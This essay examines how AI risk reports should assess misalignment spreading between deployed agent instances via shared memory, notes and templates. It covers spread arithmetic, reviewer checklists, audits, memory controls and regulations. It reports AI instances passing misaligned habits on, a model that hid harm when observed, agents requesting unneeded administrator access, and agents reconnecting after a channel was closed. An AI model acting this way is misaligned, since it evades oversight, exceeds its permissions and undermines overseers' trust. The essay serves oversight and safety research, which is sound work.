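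The same model can be used to test the claim about response time. With R at 2 and full monitoring, there is a 53% chance that nobody has detected anything by the time 63 instances are affected. Suppose the first warning comes at 127 instances, each round takes a day, and the company needs three days to close the channel. By the time it closes, 1,023 instances are affected, about eight times as many as at the first warning, even though three days may be a fast response by most standards.

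Real chains would be less regular. If the number of instances each one affects varied at random around an average of two (following a Poisson distribution), about one chain in five would die out. The estimate also assumes that an instance is already misaligned and spreading its misalignment. If there were a 10% chance of such an instance arising during the period a report covers, the chance of an undetected chain of 511 would be about 0.56%, before allowing for chains that die out. The developer would still have to estimate how much harm those instances could do.

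### Judging a report

Since risk reports still rely largely on self-reporting, as the research organisation GovAI notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a reviewer can learn a good deal from whether the developer provides numbers that someone else could check. These questions cover the main points:

1. Does the report list every channel, with the number of instances that read it?
2. How many sessions support the claim that triggers are rare, and how many of them involved long or ambitious tasks?
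3. What is the upper limit on R for the channel with the most readers?
4. Which channels do the monitors not read, and what happened when testers planted messages in the others?
5. In a drill or a real incident, how long did the company take to close a channel after the first warning?
6. What could the affected instances do in that time that nobody could undo?
7. Does the overall conclusion use these answers, and say how long it should remain valid?
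8. Has anyone outside the company seen the evidence missing from the public version?

Few developers could answer all of these today. Saying "we don't know" is much better than silence, provided the developer lowers its confidence to match. A list of limitations that never affects the risk rating is a sign of a weak report. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's August report concedes versions of his objections in several places and then leaves its conclusions unchanged.

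Another is evidence that couldn't have revealed a problem. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that part of Anthropic's February Risk Report didn't adequately support its conclusion. The reviewers thought a staff survey in the report provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. A survey in which staff say they haven't noticed any spread would have the same problems, and would also miss anything in files they never opened.

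Vague promises are a further warning sign. Anthropic wrote in August that mitigation should be possible for one pathway and that it would invest the necessary resources if required. Mowshowitz asks for a commitment that specifies what the company would do and when. To address spread, a developer could commit to closing a shared memory file if a planted message reached more than a stated number of instances without anyone noticing.

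Reviewers should also check whether several arguments depend on the same assumption. If a model can hide its intentions better than the developer thinks, it may be stealthy enough to spread misalignment, the clean record of earlier models may be weaker evidence of safety, and monitors may miss what it writes. A report therefore shouldn't count the model's limited stealth, the clean record and the monitoring as three independent reassurances. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges in its August report that many of its other claims would fail if its models had strong covert capabilities. A developer can show how much depends on the assumption that its models lack these capabilities by recalculating its overall estimate without it.

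## Keeping the assessment valid during deployment

A risk report can be accurate on the day of release and wrong three months later, even if the model's weights haven't changed, because staff give the agents longer tasks and connect new tools, and memory files fill up. The first claims to go out of date will probably be that triggers are rare and that few instances would pass misalignment on, since both depend on what instances read.

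In a 2025 post for Redwood Research, Mallen listed countermeasures to misalignment that spreads during deployment. He saw two advantages that a developer would lack against a model that left training with a hidden goal. Most instances are trustworthy at first and can help, and the developer can almost always restore the model to its original state. He thought that repeated audits, review by an instance without the shared memory, and help from the model itself might together remove much of the risk without making the model much less useful. He cited no experiments for this, so it is best treated as informed opinion.

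### Repeating the audit

Once a deployment has built up real memory, testers can repeat the audit with and without a copy of that memory. How often they need to do this depends on how fast a disposition might spread. If its reach doubled every week, it could grow about 8,000-fold between audits 13 weeks apart, but only 16-fold between audits four weeks apart.

Repeating the assessment during deployment mainly takes staff time, and Mallen notes that the auditing team may already be busy with the next model. A developer could save effort by repeating only the scenarios that involve long tasks or shared files. It could also add a few honeypots, which are staged opportunities for the model to misbehave.

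An audit that is repeated unchanged will miss the same things each time. In its September 2026 review of four security incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within the permitted scope. It has since added one to its pre-release tests, and has built others that recreate parts of other companies' incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face. Repeat audits could also add tests based on recent incidents, though these would cover only what has already gone wrong somewhere.

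### Splitting, clearing and reading the memory

Separate memory stores limit how far one bad note can spread. If 1,000 instances are divided equally among ten stores, at most 100 instances can read a given note directly. Separate stores can also be compared. If only the instances on one store have started skipping a check, the cause is probably in that store. A few instances without any memory would provide another baseline. However, each group has to learn the same useful lessons for itself, and separate stores limit spread only through memory. People and shared code can still carry a habit from one group to another.

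Periodic deletion limits how long a bad note lasts. The developer could instead restore an earlier copy of the memory or, if it keeps training the model during use, return to an earlier checkpoint (a saved version of the weights). Deleting and restoring both discard useful knowledge, and restoring works only if someone knows roughly when the trouble began. The developer should keep a sealed copy of whatever it deletes so that investigators can examine it. Deletion fails when the disposition has already spread elsewhere. After OpenAI erased its agents' first message board, agents were communicating again within a day of the evaluations resuming.

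Storing memory as readable text makes the other measures easier, because staff can search it, compare versions and trace a habit to an entry. Mallen warns that a developer that insists on text could fall behind one whose models store their internal activations directly. Text can also contain cues that people don't recognise as harmful.

A more ordinary failure is that nobody reads the shared notebook. The blog post *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* observes that as tasks get longer, people check progress scores, test results and the model's own summaries instead of the work itself. That helps explain how an objection could sit in a notebook for three days before anyone found it. A developer could assign a named person to read a random sample of entries every week.

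### Asking other instances, and the model itself

Review by a fresh instance that doesn't share the working instance's memory takes more compute than a check inside the working instance, which could reuse earlier computation. The developer also has to decide how much context to give the reviewer. It may miss a bad action if it can't see the notes in that memory, but giving it the notes exposes it to the same memory the review was meant to exclude.

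One compromise would be to run two reviews, one with only the actions and tool results and one that also includes the relevant notes, and have a person check the cases where the two disagree. The Mythos 5 incident gives this some support, since fresh instances judged the evidence better without the model's earlier reasoning.

The developer can also ask the model periodically whether its memory shows signs of a misaligned idea spreading. This takes little effort, and an instance can read far more memory entries than staff can. It should work best early on, because an instance that reads an idea and endorses it may choose not to report it. The answers may depend on who the model thinks will see them. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about the harm its actions might have caused, the model's answers were inconsistent, and it admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer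 would see them. Mallen suggests that training the model to be honest would make its help more reliable.

He also suggests checks that don't depend on the model's honesty. The developer can count how often instances refer to each entry and look into unusual patterns, or find entries that change behaviour in worrying ways, for example by running the same task with and without them. Both checks would flag many harmless entries, since useful entries also become popular and change what instances do. Before a memory feature goes live, the model can help write artificial memory banks containing misaligned ideas, which testers can use to measure how easily the ideas spread.

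### Training for a stable character

If bad notes couldn't easily change a model's character, the model would have some protection in every channel, including any its developer failed to list. In his 2026 post for Redwood Research, Mallen mentions that developers may need models with a more stable character, along with continual auditing and targeted controls, once they can no longer rely on models being poor at stealthy long-term planning.

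Some evidence suggests that training can help. Anthropic found that more alignment training during reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a test not used in training. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved harmfully about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. But the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the results may not carry over to real systems. The simulation also didn't test whether notes from other instances could change the models' behaviour.

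Training can't help a deployment already under way unless the developer replaces the weights. A very stable character could also be a disadvantage if training left a fault in it, because the fault would be just as hard to change.

### Events that should reopen the report

A developer should list in advance the events that would make it revise the report. Mowshowitz recalls that safety policies were originally meant to contain if-then commitments, in which a company agrees beforehand how it will respond to an event. He now expects companies to change or find a way to ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. A company could explain away an unlisted event even more easily. The list could go in a section on observations that could change the risk assessment, like the one in Anthropic's April report.

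At least four kinds of event should be on it:

| Event | What it does to the earlier evidence | First response |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool or memory feature | Adds channels or readers, so the upper limit on R may be too low | Recalculate the limit before switching the feature on |
| A sharp rise in autonomous use | Makes long, ambitious tasks more common than in the tests, with fewer people reading the work | Count how many tested sessions resembled the new ones |
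| A first case of spread | Ends the clean record | Save the records, close the channel and trace every reader |
| A gap found in monitoring | Removes any reassurance from the lack of warnings in that area | Search the unmonitored records and redo the estimate |

"Sharp" needs a numerical definition, or staff will later argue about what counts. A developer might choose a doubling in the typical time agents work without human input, or a tenfold rise in the number of sessions longer than a day.

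Monitoring gaps can stay open for a long time. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic first deployed models with bioweapon filters in May 2025 but left them off for the contractors' chats until April 2026. It published its first full Risk Report during that gap, which it disclosed in August. The filters guard against misuse, not the spread of misalignment, but a gap in monitoring between instances could last just as long.

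The first explanation of an incident may also need revising. In July, Anthropic described its models' intrusions as closer to operational failures, partly because Claude had repeatedly referred to the real internet as a simulation. By September, after rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence and examining the models' internal activity, it had concluded that the behaviour was misaligned. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. If a developer decides that a first case of spread was only a configuration error, it should set a date to check that conclusion.

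### Adding shared memory after three months

Suppose a company releases a model in January and claims in its risk report that R is far below 1. In 300 continuation tests, no instance continued inherited sabotage, which puts the upper limit on the chance that any one reader continues it at 1%. In the logs, an instance's notes reach at most three others, so the upper limit on R is 0.03.

In April, the company plans to connect all its agents to one shared memory. It expects about 400 instances to read a typical entry during the eight weeks before the entry expires. The same tests now allow a much higher R:

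0.01 × 400 = 4

The model and the test results are the same as in January, but they no longer support the claim. The company considers several ways to restore it:

- **More tests.** If 1,200 tests in total produced no continuation, the limit per reader would fall to 0.25% and the limit on R to 1, which leaves no margin.
- **Shorter storage.** If instances read entries at a steady rate, deleting them after one week would cut the readers to 50 and the limit on R to 0.5. But the agents would lose most of what they learned.
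- **Separate stores.** Dividing the agents among 20 stores would cut the readers to 20 and the limit on R to 0.2.

The company chooses separate stores. Before switching the feature on, it publishes a short addendum with the new figures. It also saves a copy of each store every week and leaves 5% of the agents without memory.

In June, it repeats part of the audit, giving instances 200 tasks with one store's memory and the same 200 without it. Instances ask for administrator access they don't need in 14 tasks with the memory and two without it. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than one time in 200. Staff trace the difference to a memory entry with advice to request full access at the start of a task because approvals are slow. One instance has also copied the advice into a project template that agents on all 20 stores use.

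The company's limit of 0.2 on R was wrong because the company counted only readers of the memory store, missing the template, and relied on tests of sabotage, which instances may resist much more strongly than a helpful-sounding tip. About 6% of instances followed the tip because of the memory, so with 20 readers, R could be as high as 1.2 if every instance that followed the tip also passed it on.

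The company deletes the entry, corrects the template and withdraws the unneeded access. Because this is its first recorded case of spread, it revises the report again, this time with a limit based on ordinary bad advice as well as sabotage.

### What the rules require

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's scaling policy, neither event in the example would clearly require an immediate update. Anthropic might conclude that shared memory makes an internal model pose significantly greater risk, and that conclusion would require a separate analysis. Adding memory to a publicly released model probably wouldn't require one.

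Anthropic would otherwise cover the change in its next regular report, as it did for other safeguards in the February Risk Report's section on changes since the previous report. A report's information can be up to 30 days old at publication, and the next report may follow six months later. An event just after the cut-off date could therefore go unreported for about seven months. Mowshowitz thinks even the one-month gap between the August report's cut-off and its publication now seems long.

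The policy doesn't mention spread, but it requires Anthropic to report anything material to its risk analysis, which should include a serious case of spread. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company has followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions are right. In September, Anthropic said it was setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about model behaviour, with criteria for what to report and when. This could shorten the delay if the criteria include spread. Citations of the policy should give the version, because Anthropic issued four between February and May 2026 and another in July.

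The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to the triggers in the table. Companies can voluntarily use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to update their report on a model when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case for accepting the model's risks. The Code's examples include access to new tools, changes in how people use the model, and serious incidents. Signatories also agree to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

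Shared memory or a serious case of spread could therefore require an update under the code. The code also lists a tendency to collude with other AI systems as a possible source of risk. But the full report goes to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary. Because the code is written for models on the EU market, it may not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, deals with internal use more directly. Large developers must publish a framework that covers catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. A developer that never assesses spread would have nothing to report about it in these summaries.

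SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The incident category closest to the spread of misalignment covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it and show a materially increased catastrophic risk. An instance that recruited others through hidden messages might qualify. The agents that copied an objection from a notebook probably wouldn't, and neither would the example agents that asked for too much access.

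New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, resembles California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. When reading it or Illinois' SB 315, a developer should check whether an incident must involve harm or deception to count, whether a new memory feature counts as a change to the model, and whether the duties cover internal use.

Anthropic's policy, the EU code and SB 53 do not name deployment-time spread as something to report. Any of them might require a developer to report a severe case, but the early, minor cases that would give the most warning could easily go unreported.

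### What outside evaluators can see

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with continuing access. Anthropic's agreement with METR to investigate the four security incidents gives some idea of what such access might include. METR can read transcripts, including some from before or after the incidents, and employees are allowed to share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, though Anthropic says it intends to allow as much time as METR needs.

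That is much better access than METR had when it reviewed the August report. But each run in these incidents involved a single instance, so investigators may have little reason to examine shared memory. To study spread, evaluators would need successive versions of the memory stores and logs of which instances read each entry. With transcripts alone, they might have to compare thousands of sessions to trace one note. If the company hasn't saved the earlier versions, evaluators can't recover them even with full access.

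Preparing records for an outsider can uncover problems. Anthropic's first search for incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set in which the model also had internet access. Staff found that set in August while assembling transcripts for METR, and it contained the fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January.
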